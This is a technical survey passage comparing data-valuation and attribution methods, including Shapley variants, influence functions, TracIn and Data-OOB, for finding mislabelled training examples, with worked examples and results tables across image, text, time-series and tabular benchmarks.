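To find how often this happens, imagine putting the n − 2 examples and a marker in a random order and letting S be everything before the marker. This gives every subset size the same chance. Of the i − 1 examples nearer than i, the number that come before the marker is equally likely to be 0, 1, and so on up to i − 1. The probability that it is less than K is therefore min(K, i)/i, which gives the recursion

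sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + [(mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K] · [min(K, i)/i].

The recursion starts from the farthest example, which is among the K nearest only when it joins fewer than K others. This happens for K of the n subset sizes. The example contributes mₙ/K each time, so sₙ = mₙ/n if n is at least K.

Suppose K = 1 and there are four neighbours, of which only the second nearest has the wrong label. Then s₄ = 0.25, and s₃ is the same because the third and fourth neighbours both have the correct label. The other two values are s₂ = 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 and s₁ = −0.25 + 1 = 0.75.

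| Neighbour | Label matches | KNN-Shapley value | Leave-one-out value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | Yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| Second | No | −0.25 | 0 |
| Third | Yes | 0.25 | 0 |
| Fourth | Yes | 0.25 | 0 |

The values add up to 1, the utility of the full set. Removing the second neighbour doesn't change the utility as long as the nearest one is present, so leave-one-out again gives the mislabelled example a value of zero, the same as two correctly labelled ones.

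The linearity condition allows one to repeat the calculation for each validation example and average the results. This averaging is essential because, for a single validation example, the recursion always ranks training examples with non-matching labels below those with matching labels, even when the non-matching examples are correctly labelled members of other classes. A correctly labelled cat doesn't match any validation dog, but it still gets a good average value if it lies close to validation cats and far from validation dogs, because near neighbours have larger effects. A mislabelled cat has the opposite pattern, but so may a correctly labelled cat that looks like a dog.

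*Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) likewise finds that disagreement with an example's neighbours is the strongest signal of a wrong label. Its soft-label utility uses the share of matching neighbours, as above, while its hard-label utility depends on the predicted class. The soft version is suited to finding all wrong labels, while the hard version concentrates on low-quality examples that decide predictions.

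Wang and Jia corrected a flaw in the original utility. If a subset has only one member and K = 5, a matching label gives a utility of 0.2, although the classifier would assign the correct class a probability of 1. Their version divides by the number of neighbours available and gives the empty subset the accuracy of random guessing. In the worked case with two classes, this lowers all four values by 0.125 and leaves their order unchanged. The practical effect is also small. Wang and Jia tested the correction on 13 datasets with 10% of labels flipped, flagging the lowest-valued tenth of examples in each. It raised F1 on seven datasets, by at most 0.015.

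### What the theory says about leave-one-out

In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2021) use KNN-Shapley in place of the Data Shapley values of other models. They first pass images through a network pretrained on different data and measure distances between the resulting features. They also give two theoretical arguments for preferring Shapley values to leave-one-out.

A score preserves the order of two examples if the higher-scoring one is also expected to raise the utility more when added to a random training set. For a nearest-neighbour classifier and a single validation example, KNN-Shapley preserves the order of every pair with different scores, whereas leave-one-out does so only when both examples are among the K nearest. This theorem assumes that the random set can include points farther from the validation example than any in the training set.

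In the worked case above, leave-one-out gives the last three neighbours the same score and so cannot order them. But the theorem's guarantee is much weaker for a realistic validation set, because with several validation examples it covers only pairs of training examples whose order is the same for all of them. A training example labelled "cat" ranks above one labelled "dog" for every validation cat and below it for every validation dog, so the guarantee does not apply to any such pair. It also concerns how useful an example is to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is not the same as whether its label is correct.

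The other argument assumes that training is stable, meaning that removing one example from a training set of size k changes the loss on any input by at most c/k, where c is a constant. For a utility based on average loss, the leave-one-out values of two examples then differ by at most c/(n − 1). Their Data Shapley values differ by at most c(1 + log(n − 1))/(n − 1). This bound is higher because Data Shapley also averages over small training sets, where a single example can change the loss more. With 1,001 examples, it is about eight times as high. Jia, Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for differentially private training, which adds random noise to hide the effect of any one example.

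Both upper limits approach zero as the training set grows, so both scores become less able to distinguish examples. Data Shapley's higher limit makes an advantage plausible but does not prove one, because the actual differences may not be larger. Sampling error, which the theorem ignores, also reduces any such advantage.

### Detection results for KNN-Shapley

Jia, Wu and colleagues followed Ghorbani and Zou's three tests. On Fashion-MNIST with 10% of labels flipped, KNN-Shapley found the flips faster than every other method they tried. TMC-Shapley and G-Shapley, which used a three-layer convolutional network, also did better than leave-one-out. KNN-Shapley also did best on the spam messages and the flowers. These results too appear only as curves. On Fashion-MNIST, KNN-Shapley gave similar curves with features from each of five pretrained networks, while leave-one-out with the same features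 did roughly as well as random inspection.

On Fashion-MNIST, KNN-Shapley may have beaten the sampling methods it stands in for partly because it used features from a network trained on the large ImageNet collection, while they relied on a small network trained on noisy labels. Better features make neighbours more likely to belong to the same class. KNN-Shapley also has no sampling error. Comparing it with the training loss of a classifier fitted to the same pretrained features would show how much the Shapley calculation itself adds, but the experiment did not include this comparison.

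KNN-Shapley is a poor approximation to the Data Shapley values of a neural network. Jia, Wu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST images, some altered to fool a classifier. They computed reference values with the estimator from *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019), which infers the values from the utilities of random groups of examples. The rank correlation with these values was 0.08 for KNN-Shapley and 0.02 for G-Shapley. The reference values are themselves estimates, and the validation set contained only altered images, so the agreement may be better on ordinary data.

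Ghorbani and Zou's health-centre data also show how much values depend on the model. They valued the 22 centres for ten kinds of cancer, and the rank correlation between values from logistic regression and from a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 0.32 and was negative for one cancer. The evidence that KNN-Shapley detects wrong labels therefore comes from the detection tests, and its values are not a reliable measure of how much each example contributes to a different model.

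### Beta Shapley changes the weights

In the four-point example, the flipped point did most of its harm in small subsets and none in the largest. Kwon and Zou found the same pattern in real data. They took 200 examples from each of several datasets, flipped 10% of the labels and measured the average contribution of flipped and correct examples at each subset size. The two groups differed clearly in small subsets, but beyond about 150 examples their 95% confidence bands overlapped in all four datasets shown. Kwon and Zou's theory predicts that contributions become noisier relative to their average size as the subsets grow. Giving every subset size equal weight therefore mixes informative contributions with many that are mostly noise.

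Beta Shapley drops the efficiency condition so that small subsets can have more weight. One draws a fraction t between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, includes each of the other examples with probability t, and measures the contribution to the resulting subset. The value is the average over many draws. In Kwon and Zou's notation, the density of t is proportional to

t^(β−1) · (1 − t)^(α−1).

With α = β = 1, every t is equally likely and the result is Data Shapley. With α = 16 and β = 1, the average t is 1/17, so subsets of 200 examples have about 12 members on average. Increasing β instead shifts the weight to large subsets, and the result approaches leave-one-out. Data Banzhaf, a related method designed for noisy utilities, corresponds to fixing t at one half.

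For the four-point example with α = 4 and β = 1, the weights for subsets of size 0 to 3 are 0.571, 0.286, 0.114 and 0.029. The flipped point's value falls from −0.375 to −0.543, and the lowest value of a correctly labelled point rises from 0.208 to 0.324, so the gap between them grows from 0.583 to 0.867. The four values now add up to 0.529 instead of 0.5, which does not matter for a ranking.

Using very small subsets can work poorly because a model often fails to train properly on one or two examples. Across 15 datasets with 10% of labels flipped, Beta Shapley with α = 16 had an average F1 of 0.458, compared with 0.442 for counting only an example's contribution when added to one other example, 0.411 for Data Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out. The best weights presumably depend on how quickly the model learns, and someone who doesn't already know of some wrong labels has no direct way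 to tune them.

### Class-wise Shapley changes the utility

Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-Shapley*, keep a Shapley average but replace overall accuracy. Two examples can raise overall accuracy by the same amount even though one improves predictions for its own class and the other worsens them. Schoch and colleagues argue that the second is more likely to be mislabelled or otherwise noisy. For an example with recorded class y, their utility is

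v = a_in · exp(a_out),

where a_in is the number of correct predictions for validation examples of class y, divided by the size of the whole validation set. The corresponding number for all other classes is a_out, so the two add up to ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 validation examples correctly, 40 from the class of the training example being valued and 30 from the other class. The utility is 0.4 × e^0.3 = 0.540. If adding the training example produces two more correct predictions in its own class, the utility rises by 0.027. If it instead produces one fewer in its own class and three more in the other, the utility rises by only 0.003. Overall accuracy rises by two percentage points in both cases.

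To estimate the values, the algorithm draws a random subset of the examples from other classes and holds it fixed. It then runs truncated Monte Carlo sampling on the examples of class y alone. It repeats this for 500 subsets and averages the results.

Whether a wrong label mainly harms its recorded class depends on the model. In the four-point example, the flipped point on its own reverses the slope and causes errors in both classes. But if a nearest-neighbour classifier stores a dog labelled "cat", most of the resulting errors will be out-of-class errors on other dogs. A small change in a_out affects the utility only a_in times as much as an equal change in a_in. With ten equally common classes, a_in is at most 0.1, so out-of-class errors affect the class-wise utility at most about a tenth as much as in-class errors.

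The detection results fit this concern, though they do not establish it. Schoch and colleagues shuffled the labels of 20% of the training examples and measured the area under the precision–recall curve. With logistic regression, the class-wise version beat TMC-Shapley on seven of nine datasets. It scored lower on the two datasets with more than two classes, forest-cover records (0.706 against 0.766) and MNIST with all ten digits (0.877 against 0.933). Schoch and colleagues instead suggest that this happened because some of the random subsets contained too few examples from the other classes.

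## Recovery on synthetic, time-series, image and text data

*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests versions of all three methods on the same text data. Comparable studies of images and time series each leave out at least one of the three. *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data* (Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2020) compares influence functions with representer points on synthetic and recorded time series. Pruthi and colleagues compare those two methods with TracIn on images, and *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares them with a larger group of methods, also on images. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares influence functions with Data Shapley on images. Of these studies, only Mercier and colleagues' also ranks examples by training loss.

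### Training loss on synthetic and time-series data

Mercier and colleagues trained neural networks on three datasets. The synthetic one has 45,000 short training series, and the task is to recognise those with an anomaly, such as a sudden peak. Character Trajectories has 1,383 training recordings of pen movements for 20 letters, and FordB has 2,520 recordings of engine noise in two classes. They flipped 10%, 25% or 50% of the labels and counted how many of the flipped labels were in the first 10%, 25% and 50% of each ranking.

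They sorted influence scores lowest first, highest first and by absolute value, computing the scores both over the whole dataset and separately for each class, which gave six rankings. They sorted representer values lowest first and highest first. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of flipped labels found after inspecting 10%, 25% and 50% of the data. For influence scores and representer values, the table shows only the best ranking of each at each depth. This favours these methods over training loss, since a user would not know in advance which ranking to choose.

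| Data | Labels flipped | Model accuracy | Training loss | Best influence ranking | Best representer ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 10% | 98.5% | 94.1 / 99.3 / 99.6 | 84.4 / 97.3 / 98.0 | 11.7 / 26.2 / 50.7 | 9.4 / 24.8 / 49.9 |
| Synthetic | 25% | 98.3% | 39.3 / 96.9 / 99.4 | 35.3 / 90.0 / 99.5 | 11.0 / 25.4 / 50.6 | 4.5 / 13.1 / 37.0 |
| Synthetic | 50% | 17.0% | 3.4 / 8.3 / 16.9 | 16.7 / 41.7 / 83.1 | 9.9 / 24.9 / 50.1 | 10.1 / 25.3 / 50.0 |
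| Characters | 10% | 94.8% | 87.7 / 97.8 / 99.3 | 81.2 / 97.1 / 100 | 38.4 / 58.0 / 80.4 | 8.7 / 23.9 / 58.0 |
| Characters | 25% | 89.7% | 39.4 / 95.4 / 100 | 33.3 / 70.7 / 98.3 | 9.9 / 26.7 / 53.6 | 9.0 / 27.2 / 52.2 |
| Characters | 50% | 88.4% | 20.0 / 49.6 / 95.8 | 20.0 / 49.6 / 91.2 | 11.4 / 28.9 / 56.0 | 10.6 / 25.0 / 49.9 |
| FordB | 10% | 66.6% | 70.9 / 92.5 / 99.2 | 45.7 / 65.0 / 99.6 | 9.4 / 26.8 / 53.1 | 11.4 / 25.2 / 48.4 |
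| FordB | 25% | 59.8% | 38.5 / 75.3 / 95.4 | 28.9 / 58.2 / 93.9 | 9.9 / 22.6 / 50.8 | 9.4 / 23.0 / 49.8 |
| FordB | 50% | 49.8% | 13.6 / 29.7 / 51.3 | 14.2 / 30.5 / 51.4 | 10.2 / 25.4 / 50.1 | 9.7 / 25.2 / 49.8 |

Some of the low numbers are close to the maximum possible. When 25% of the labels are flipped, the first 10% of the data can contain at most 40% of the flips, and training loss found 39.3% on the synthetic data.

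Training loss found more flips than the best influence ranking in 16 of the 27 combinations and tied with it in two. Influence functions led in the other nine. In three of those, the lead was less than one percentage point and appeared only after inspecting half the data. The other six were the synthetic data and FordB with 50% of labels flipped, where the models had failed to learn the task. The lead on FordB was again below one point, but on the synthetic data, influence functions found 83.1% of the flips after inspecting half the data, compared with 16.9% for training loss.

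Mercier and colleagues take this to mean that influence functions depend less on whether the model has learned the task. The results may have a simpler explanation. In a two-class problem, flipping half the labels at random removes all information about the true classes. (Characters has 20 classes, so the correct label is still the most common one for each letter, and the model still reached 88.4% accuracy.) Suppose the network then assigns every synthetic series to one class, which is the true class of only 17% of them. Its accuracy would be 17%, as observed. Its loss would be high for every series labelled as the other class, and only 17% of those labels are flipped. Inspecting the half of the data with the highest loss would therefore find 17% of the flipped labels, and inspecting the half with the lowest loss would find the other 83%.

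The influence rankings split in the same way. Two of the six found 83.1% of the flips and the other four found 16.9%. The large lead therefore comes from trying both directions for influence scores but only one for training loss.

Even when the model had learned the task, the better direction for sorting whole-dataset influence scores differed between datasets. With 10% of labels flipped and 10% of examples inspected, sorting from the highest score found 82.7% of the flips on the synthetic data and 9.1% on FordB, while sorting from the lowest found 12.5% and 45.7%. Sorting by class-wise absolute values avoids having to choose a direction. It found 84.4% of the flips on the synthetic data, 81.2% on Characters and 29.1% on FordB, compared with 94.1%, 87.7% and 70.9% for training loss.

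These results do not directly contradict the spam test by Koh and Liang, where influence functions outperformed training loss. That test used self-influence, which has the same sign for every example. Mercier and colleagues use the sign to distinguish helpful from harmful examples, so they probably measured influence on other examples' predictions. At least one of Mercier and colleagues' baselines also contains an error. On the synthetic data with 25% of labels flipped, inspecting 10% of the examples in random order found only 4.5% of the flips. The expected figure is 10%, and with about 11,000 flips, chance would hardly ever move it by more than one percentage point.

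Representer values did little better than random order in most of the tests. Mercier and colleagues describe an extra training step based on the network's outputs before the softmax, but do not say which targets it used. Their description suggests that they used the representer version for trained models, which fits a substitute to the outputs instead of the recorded labels. If so, the weights would contain little information about the labels. Sorting by signed instead of absolute values is a less likely cause of the poor results. On the synthetic data with 10% flips, the lowest tenth of the values contained 11.7% of the flips and the highest tenth 10.4%, so sorting by absolute value would hardly have helped.

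Mercier and colleagues also tried adding normalised scores. On the Characters dataset, with 10% of labels flipped and 10% of examples inspected, the best combination added one of the influence scores to training loss and raised recovery from 87.7% to 89.9%, or three more of the 138 flipped labels. They chose this combination after seeing the results.

### TracIn and the use of earlier checkpoints

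TracIn measures how much each training example reduced the loss on another example during training. A gradient step on example z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ). To first order, this reduces the loss on z′ by η∇L(z, θ) · ∇L(z′, θ). Adding up these reductions over all steps that used z gives its total effect. Replaying every step would take too long, so Pruthi and colleagues use checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved during training:

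TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z, θₖ) · ∇L(z′, θₖ),

where θₖ are the parameters at checkpoint k and ηₖ is the learning rate around that time. A positive value means that z helped with z′, the reverse of the sign convention in the influence formula above. The method needs no Hessian and does not assume that training has reached a minimum.

Pruthi and colleagues find wrong labels by setting z′ = z, which makes the score a weighted sum of squared gradient lengths. In the four-point example, suppose training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and we save checkpoints at the start and near the end, at θ = 0.1. At the start, the flipped point and the correctly labelled point at −2 both have a squared gradient of 4, because the model has not yet learned anything that distinguishes them. At θ = 0.1, the values are 5.76 and 2.56. The TracIn scores are 0.976 for the flipped point, 0.656 for the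 point at −2 and 0.181 for each of the other two.

A checkpoint can also come too late, after the network has memorised the wrong labels, so Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily.

One test used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-56, an image network, with 10% of the labels changed to the highest-scoring wrong class. TracIn found more than 80% of the changed labels in the first 20% of its ranking, while influence functions and representer points found less than 50%. All three methods used only the final layer, and the representer ranking used |α|, as Yeh and colleagues proposed.

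The network had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. Of the 50,000 training labels, 5,000 had been flipped, yet the network's accuracy on this corrupted set was 99.6%, so it disagreed with only about 200 labels. Influence functions and representer points used only the final model, in which flipped and correct examples looked much alike. TracIn used nine checkpoints, starting at epoch 30 of 270 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Its use of earlier checkpoints probably explains much of its lead.

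For the final layer, the squared gradient length equals the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the recorded label, multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. Much like the loss, this distance measures how badly the model fits the label. TracIn's ranking may therefore resemble a ranking by average training loss over the same nine checkpoints. The experiment does not include that average, which would be the natural baseline.

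The checkpoints found different flips. Within the first tenth of the ranking, the checkpoint from epoch 30 found relatively many mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 found more trucks. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that the network learns the classes at different times. TracIn also found more flips than the other two methods on MNIST. The MNIST network was small enough to calculate the sum over every training step, but this worked only slightly better than using checkpoints.

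TracIn is closely related to in-run Data Shapley, a recent version of Data Shapley that treats each training step as a game in which the examples in the batch share the resulting drop in validation loss. To first order, an example's contribution to that drop does not depend on the rest of the batch, so averaging it over subsets, as the Shapley value does, gives the same gradient product that TracIn uses. A second-order version adds a correction for interactions between examples. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) compared this version with TracIn and found that both detected mislabelled examples very well, with very similar curves.

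### What the score measures can change the winner

Influence functions and TracIn can also measure a training example's effect on trusted examples, whose labels someone has verified. Researchers usually measure the effect on the loss. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also tests the effect on the logit, which is the model's raw score for the correct class, and on the margin, which is that score minus the highest score for any other class.

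They trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% uniform label noise and used 5,000 other images as the trusted set. They tested TracIn, influence functions computed with LiSSA, and a single gradient product, which uses only one model. The table gives recovery rates after inspecting 10% of the training set, calculated from their precision figures. The maximum is 50%, because twice as many images are mislabelled as are inspected, and a random order finds about 10%.

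| Method | Effect on loss | Effect on logit | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient product | 26% | 19% | 26% |
| TracIn | 27% | 42% | 35% |
| Influence functions (LiSSA) | 33% | 25% | 39% |

Influence functions did better than TracIn when both measured the effect on the loss, but TracIn did much better when both measured the effect on the logit. Using only the loss would have ranked the methods differently from using the best measure for each.

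The results also depend on how much of the ranking is inspected. With the logit, the single gradient product and influence functions both reached a precision of 99.5% in the first 1% of the ranking, even though the logit gave them their lowest recovery at 10%. TracIn with the loss had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than random over the whole ranking, yet 81% of the examples in its first 1% had wrong labels. AUROC would be misleading here for someone who can inspect only a small share of the data.

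The logit may suit TracIn because its gradient does not shrink, as the gradient of the loss does, when the model's prediction for a trusted image improves. With the loss, images that the model already classifies confidently hardly affect the score. But this reasoning would also apply to influence functions, which did worse with the logit at this depth. Li, Zhao and colleagues recommend testing several measures for each method and task.

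### Data Shapley and KNN-Shapley on images

Wang, Song and colleagues tested Data Shapley and influence functions on the same 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 10% random label noise. They used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and repeated the test with three corrupted datasets. The table shows the average AUROC and its standard deviation for five of the seven methods.

| Method | AUROC | Standard deviation |
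|---|---|---|
| KNN-Shapley | 0.760 | 0.018 |
| Data value embedding | 0.667 | 0.031 |
| Influence functions | 0.654 | 0.054 |
| Data Shapley | 0.582 | 0.029 |
| TRAK | 0.511 | 0.012 |

Wang, Song and colleagues propose data value embedding, which estimates the effect of removing an example from a particular training step, accounting for how later steps change that effect. TRAK compresses gradients with random projections before comparing them, and usually averages over several independently trained models. The differences between influence functions and data value embedding are well within the variation between runs.

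Data Shapley scored low mainly because its values were estimated from only 1,000 training runs, enough for one untruncated random order. Wang, Song and colleagues likewise attribute the low score to inefficient sampling and the randomness of retraining. Values estimated from many more runs could rank the images better.

KNN-Shapley avoids both problems but depends on good features. In this test it used ResNet-18 features and came first. In *Losing is for Cherishing* (2025), which flipped 20% of the labels in samples of 1,000, Shapley-based methods did well on Fashion-MNIST. But on CIFAR-10 the performance of Data Shapley and KNN-Shapley dropped quickly, especially that of KNN-Shapley. Different features could explain the conflicting results, since photographs of the same class can look very different pixel by pixel.

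Deng and colleagues used the dattri library to compare influence functions, TracIn, representer points and TRAK at finding mislabelled images in samples of 5,000. The library leaves out Data Shapley because of the computation needed for retraining. They ranked each image by its attribution score for itself. On MNIST, most of the methods beat a random order with both a logistic regression and a small neural network, and some had an AUROC close to 1. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, only TRAK had an AUROC above 0.5. The paper shows the AUROC values only in charts.

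This result differs from TRAK's last place in the table above, possibly because Wang, Song and colleagues ran TRAK with a single trained model, while Deng and colleagues also tested averages over 10 and 50 models. The failure of the other methods on CIFAR-10 resembles what happens after memorisation, but Deng and colleagues do not report the training accuracy that would confirm this.

One variant could not identify mislabelled images because it gives every image the same self-influence score. It divides the dot product of two gradients by their lengths, which gives their cosine similarity, and a gradient's cosine similarity with itself is always 1.

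The dattri results are also somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues report each method's best result over a range of settings. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) has a similar limitation. It divides each image's self-influence by the sum of that image's highest scores, and the best number of scores to sum was 10 for ResNet-18 and 100 for a vision transformer.

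### All three methods on text

Estimating Data Shapley values for a language model would normally require fine-tuning it thousands of times. Wang, Lin and colleagues replace fine-tuning with kernel regression, which predicts an example's label from the labels of similar training examples. Two examples count as similar if changing the pretrained model's parameters would affect its outputs for both in similar ways. Their method, FreeShap, calculates the similarity of each pair of examples once. To train on a subset, it solves a regression using only the similarities within that subset. It then estimates Shapley values from random orders of the examples in the usual way.

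To check the approximation, Wang, Lin and colleagues estimated values for samples of 500 examples by actually fine-tuning BERT, a small language model. On four datasets, the rank correlation with these values was between 0.53 and 0.73 for FreeShap and between 0.32 and 0.58 for G-Shapley.

The FreeShap paper tested detection by flipping 10% of the labels in four datasets and fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model, on each. Two datasets contained film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, one contained sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not, and one contained sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second. FreeShap found the flipped labels significantly faster than influence functions, TracIn and representer points in seven of the eight experiments, and about equally fast in the other. It also found them earlier with Llama 2, a larger model. The paper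 shows the recovery rates only as curves.

This is good evidence for FreeShap over the particular scores it was compared with, but weaker evidence for ranking the three methods in general. All the scores measured an example's effect on test examples, and inspection started with the lowest scores. The comparison therefore did not use the self-influence versions of influence functions and TracIn, or the |α| ranking of Yeh and colleagues for representer points. It also left out training loss.

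Wang, Lin and colleagues attribute FreeShap's success to its use of small subsets, where a wrong label does more harm. Its substitute model, a kernel regression, may also matter because it takes its similarities from the pretrained network, which was not trained on the flipped labels. The other three scores come from a network fine-tuned on those labels. Computing leave-one-out values with the same kernel regression would show how much of the advantage comes from the Shapley average.

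### Which layers of a language model to use

Computing gradients for all the parameters of a large language model takes a lot of computation, so people often use only some layers. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested which layers work best for influence scores. They mislabelled some examples in eight datasets from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and fine-tuned four models with a few hundred million to seven billion parameters. For each score, they then removed the worst-ranked 30% of training examples and fine-tuned again, with ten random seeds per setting.

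Besides TracIn and cosine similarity, they used DataInf, an influence function that approximates the inverse Hessian by averaging the inverses of simpler matrices, one per training example. All three scores measured effects on validation examples, so cosine similarity did not have the problem described above. Each setting's win rate is the share of its pairwise comparisons in which it had the higher test accuracy.

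Early and middle attention layers usually gave the best results. In Mistral 7B, the largest model, DataInf had its highest win rate, 0.71, with layers 8 to 15 of 32. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, layers 7 to 13 were among the best for both cosine similarity and DataInf. In RoBERTa-Large, however, DataInf did best with the last six of 24 attention layers. The classification head, the final layer that produces the prediction, generally did worst when Vitel and Chhabra averaged the scores. This is relevant to earlier comparisons on images, in which several methods used only the final layer, but it may not hold outside fine-tuned language models.

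The method of combining scores can matter as much as the choice of layer. A few very large values can outweigh all the others in an average. Vitel and Chhabra instead have each validation example and layer vote for the training examples with the worst scores, using only validation examples that the model classifies correctly. In Mistral 7B, voting moved TracIn with the classification head from 12th place to a tie for first. However, it made cosine similarity perform worse.

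On Llama-3.2 1B, no influence score with averaging beat random removal. DataInf with layers 4 to 7 only matched it, with a win rate of 0.64. The mislabelled examples were concentrated at both ends of the ranking, so inspecting only the low end would miss the many that were ranked among the most helpful.

Vitel and Chhabra also propose a noise detection rate, which is the recovery rate at a fixed depth, here 30%. With averaged scores, its rank correlation with test accuracy after removal and retraining was between 0.4 and 0.7, depending on the model and score. With voting, it reached 0.9 for DataInf on Mistral 7B but was only 0.2 for cosine similarity on Llama. A high recovery rate is therefore often, but not always, associated with a better model after deletion. If 10% of the labels were wrong, removing the top 30% of examples would delete two correctly labelled examples for every wrong one,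 even with a perfect ranking.

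## Recovery on tabular data

No published study appears to run influence functions, representer points and Data Shapley in their original forms on the same tabular data and count the wrong labels each finds. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) covers all three, but as ways of choosing useful training data. The spam tests by Koh and Liang and by Ghorbani and Zou each covered only one method. The closest comparison is a study of decision trees that tests a counterpart of each method. Other studies compare some of the methods using logistic regression, nearest neighbours or neural networks.

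### Nine scores with logistic regression

In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared nine ways of scoring training examples. They used six tabular datasets, each with two classes and between 6 and 89 columns. They drew 1,000 training rows and 100 validation rows from each dataset, flipped 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the training labels, and repeated the test 50 times. The model was logistic regression for every method except KNN-Shapley, which has its own nearest-neighbour classifier.

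Many tests set the cut-off at the true noise rate, which a user would not know. Jiang and colleagues instead split each method's scores into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar values. They flagged every row in the group with the lower average and computed F1.

This rule is realistic, but it makes F1 depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Suppose a method ranks perfectly, placing all 200 flipped rows below the 800 correct ones. F1 is 0.67 if k-means flags the lowest 400 rows, but 0.40 if it flags only the lowest 50. With random scores, k-means flags about half the rows, which gives an F1 of 0.29 at a noise rate of 20%, compared with 0.33 for flagging every row.

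Data-OOB was the best method. It trains many models, each on rows drawn at random with replacement, and scores a row by how often the models that did not train on it predict its recorded label. On MiniBooNE, a particle-physics dataset, with 20% of labels flipped, its F1 was 0.65. KNN-Shapley came second with 0.53, and random scores reached 0.29.

Across the datasets, Data Shapley, KNN-Shapley, Beta Shapley and DVRL (which learns a weight for each row by reinforcement learning) ranked in the middle and clearly beat random scores. Leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf, AME (a regression-based method) and a method labelled "influence function" did about as well as random scores. The results for images and text were similar.

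Data-OOB resembles training loss more than Data Shapley. It measures how badly models fit a row's recorded label, but uses only models trained without that row, which cannot have memorised the label. It also needs no validation rows. The benchmark does not include training loss, so we cannot tell how much of Data-OOB's lead comes from leaving rows out and how much a loss ranking would have achieved.

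Leave-one-out probably did badly because, with only 100 validation rows, removing one training row usually leaves accuracy unchanged.

### An "influence function" without gradients

The weak result for the "influence function" is little evidence about Koh and Liang's method, because the benchmark instead used Feldman and Zhang's estimator, which involves no gradient or Hessian. This estimator trains many models on random subsets of the data. A row's score is the average validation accuracy of the models trained with that row minus the average for those trained without it.

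In this test, each of 1,000 models trained on 700 of the 1,000 rows, so a given row was in about 700 subsets and absent from about 300. If accuracy varies between subsets with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the difference between the average accuracies with and without the row has a standard error of about 0.07 points. A flipped row would have to change one of the 100 validation predictions in about 7% of the models to shift its score by that much. Subsets of 700 rows are also large, and Kwon and Zou found that flipped and correct examples are easiest to tell apart in small subsets.

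The name "influence function" is ambiguous in later work too. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* flipped 5% of the labels in twelve datasets, ten of them tabular, and flagged the 5% of rows with the lowest scores. KNN-Shapley with the soft-label utility and an "influence function" had much higher F1 than the other methods, including leave-one-out and Beta Shapley. The paper describes this influence function as gradient-based and cites Koh and Liang, but took the code from the OpenDataVal library, so it is unclear whether the Hessian formula or the subset estimate produced the good result. If it was the subset estimate, the different cut-off may explain part of the improvement.

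The same study also reversed the labels of the lowest-scoring rows and retrained. With the soft-label scores, accuracy often did not change after the first few corrections, even though many of those rows had flipped labels. A flipped row surrounded by correctly labelled ones rarely decides a nearest-neighbour prediction. Ranking by the hard-label scores identified fewer flipped rows, but correcting those rows raised accuracy more.

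### Sampled Shapley values and leave-one-out

Schoch and colleagues tested their class-wise version of Data Shapley on nine datasets. Five are tabular, with the task of predicting diabetes, advertisement clicks, forest cover, computer activity (CPU) or speech sound type (Phoneme). The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve after they shuffled 20% of the labels. "Data Shapley" here means truncated Monte Carlo estimates, and the second model is a support vector machine (SVM) with a curved decision boundary.

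| Dataset | Logistic: class-wise | Logistic: Data Shapley | Logistic: leave-one-out | SVM: class-wise | SVM: Data Shapley | SVM: leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.816 | 0.689 | 0.149 | 0.855 | 0.769 | 0.200 |
| Covertype | 0.706 | 0.766 | 0.179 | 0.712 | 0.618 | 0.196 |
| CPU | 0.785 | 0.779 | 0.207 | 0.808 | 0.671 | 0.189 |
| Diabetes | 0.441 | 0.355 | 0.194 | 0.412 | 0.362 | 0.210 |
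| Phoneme | 0.575 | 0.535 | 0.222 | 0.579 | 0.555 | 0.255 |

A random order would score about 0.2 if every shuffled label changed, so leave-one-out was close to random on all five datasets. Data Shapley did far better on each one, but its lead varied widely. With logistic regression, it scored 0.779 on the CPU dataset and only 0.355 on Diabetes.

The class-wise version beat Data Shapley in nine of these ten comparisons, but a replication only partly reproduced this result. Semmler and de Benito Delgado (2024), in *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation* repeated the test with logistic regression, using 500 training and 500 validation rows for most datasets and running each method 20 times on the same split. Data Shapley matched or beat the class-wise version at finding corrupted labels on most of the nine datasets. The class-wise version clearly won only on Click and Covertype.

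The two studies disagree about Covertype, where Data Shapley had the higher score in the original logistic regression test. The rarest of the dataset's seven classes makes up 0.5% of the rows, or two or three rows in a training set of 500, so a different random split could easily change which method scores higher. In their summary, Semmler and de Benito Delgado still recommend the class-wise version for finding corrupted labels, which is hard to reconcile with their own results on most of the datasets.

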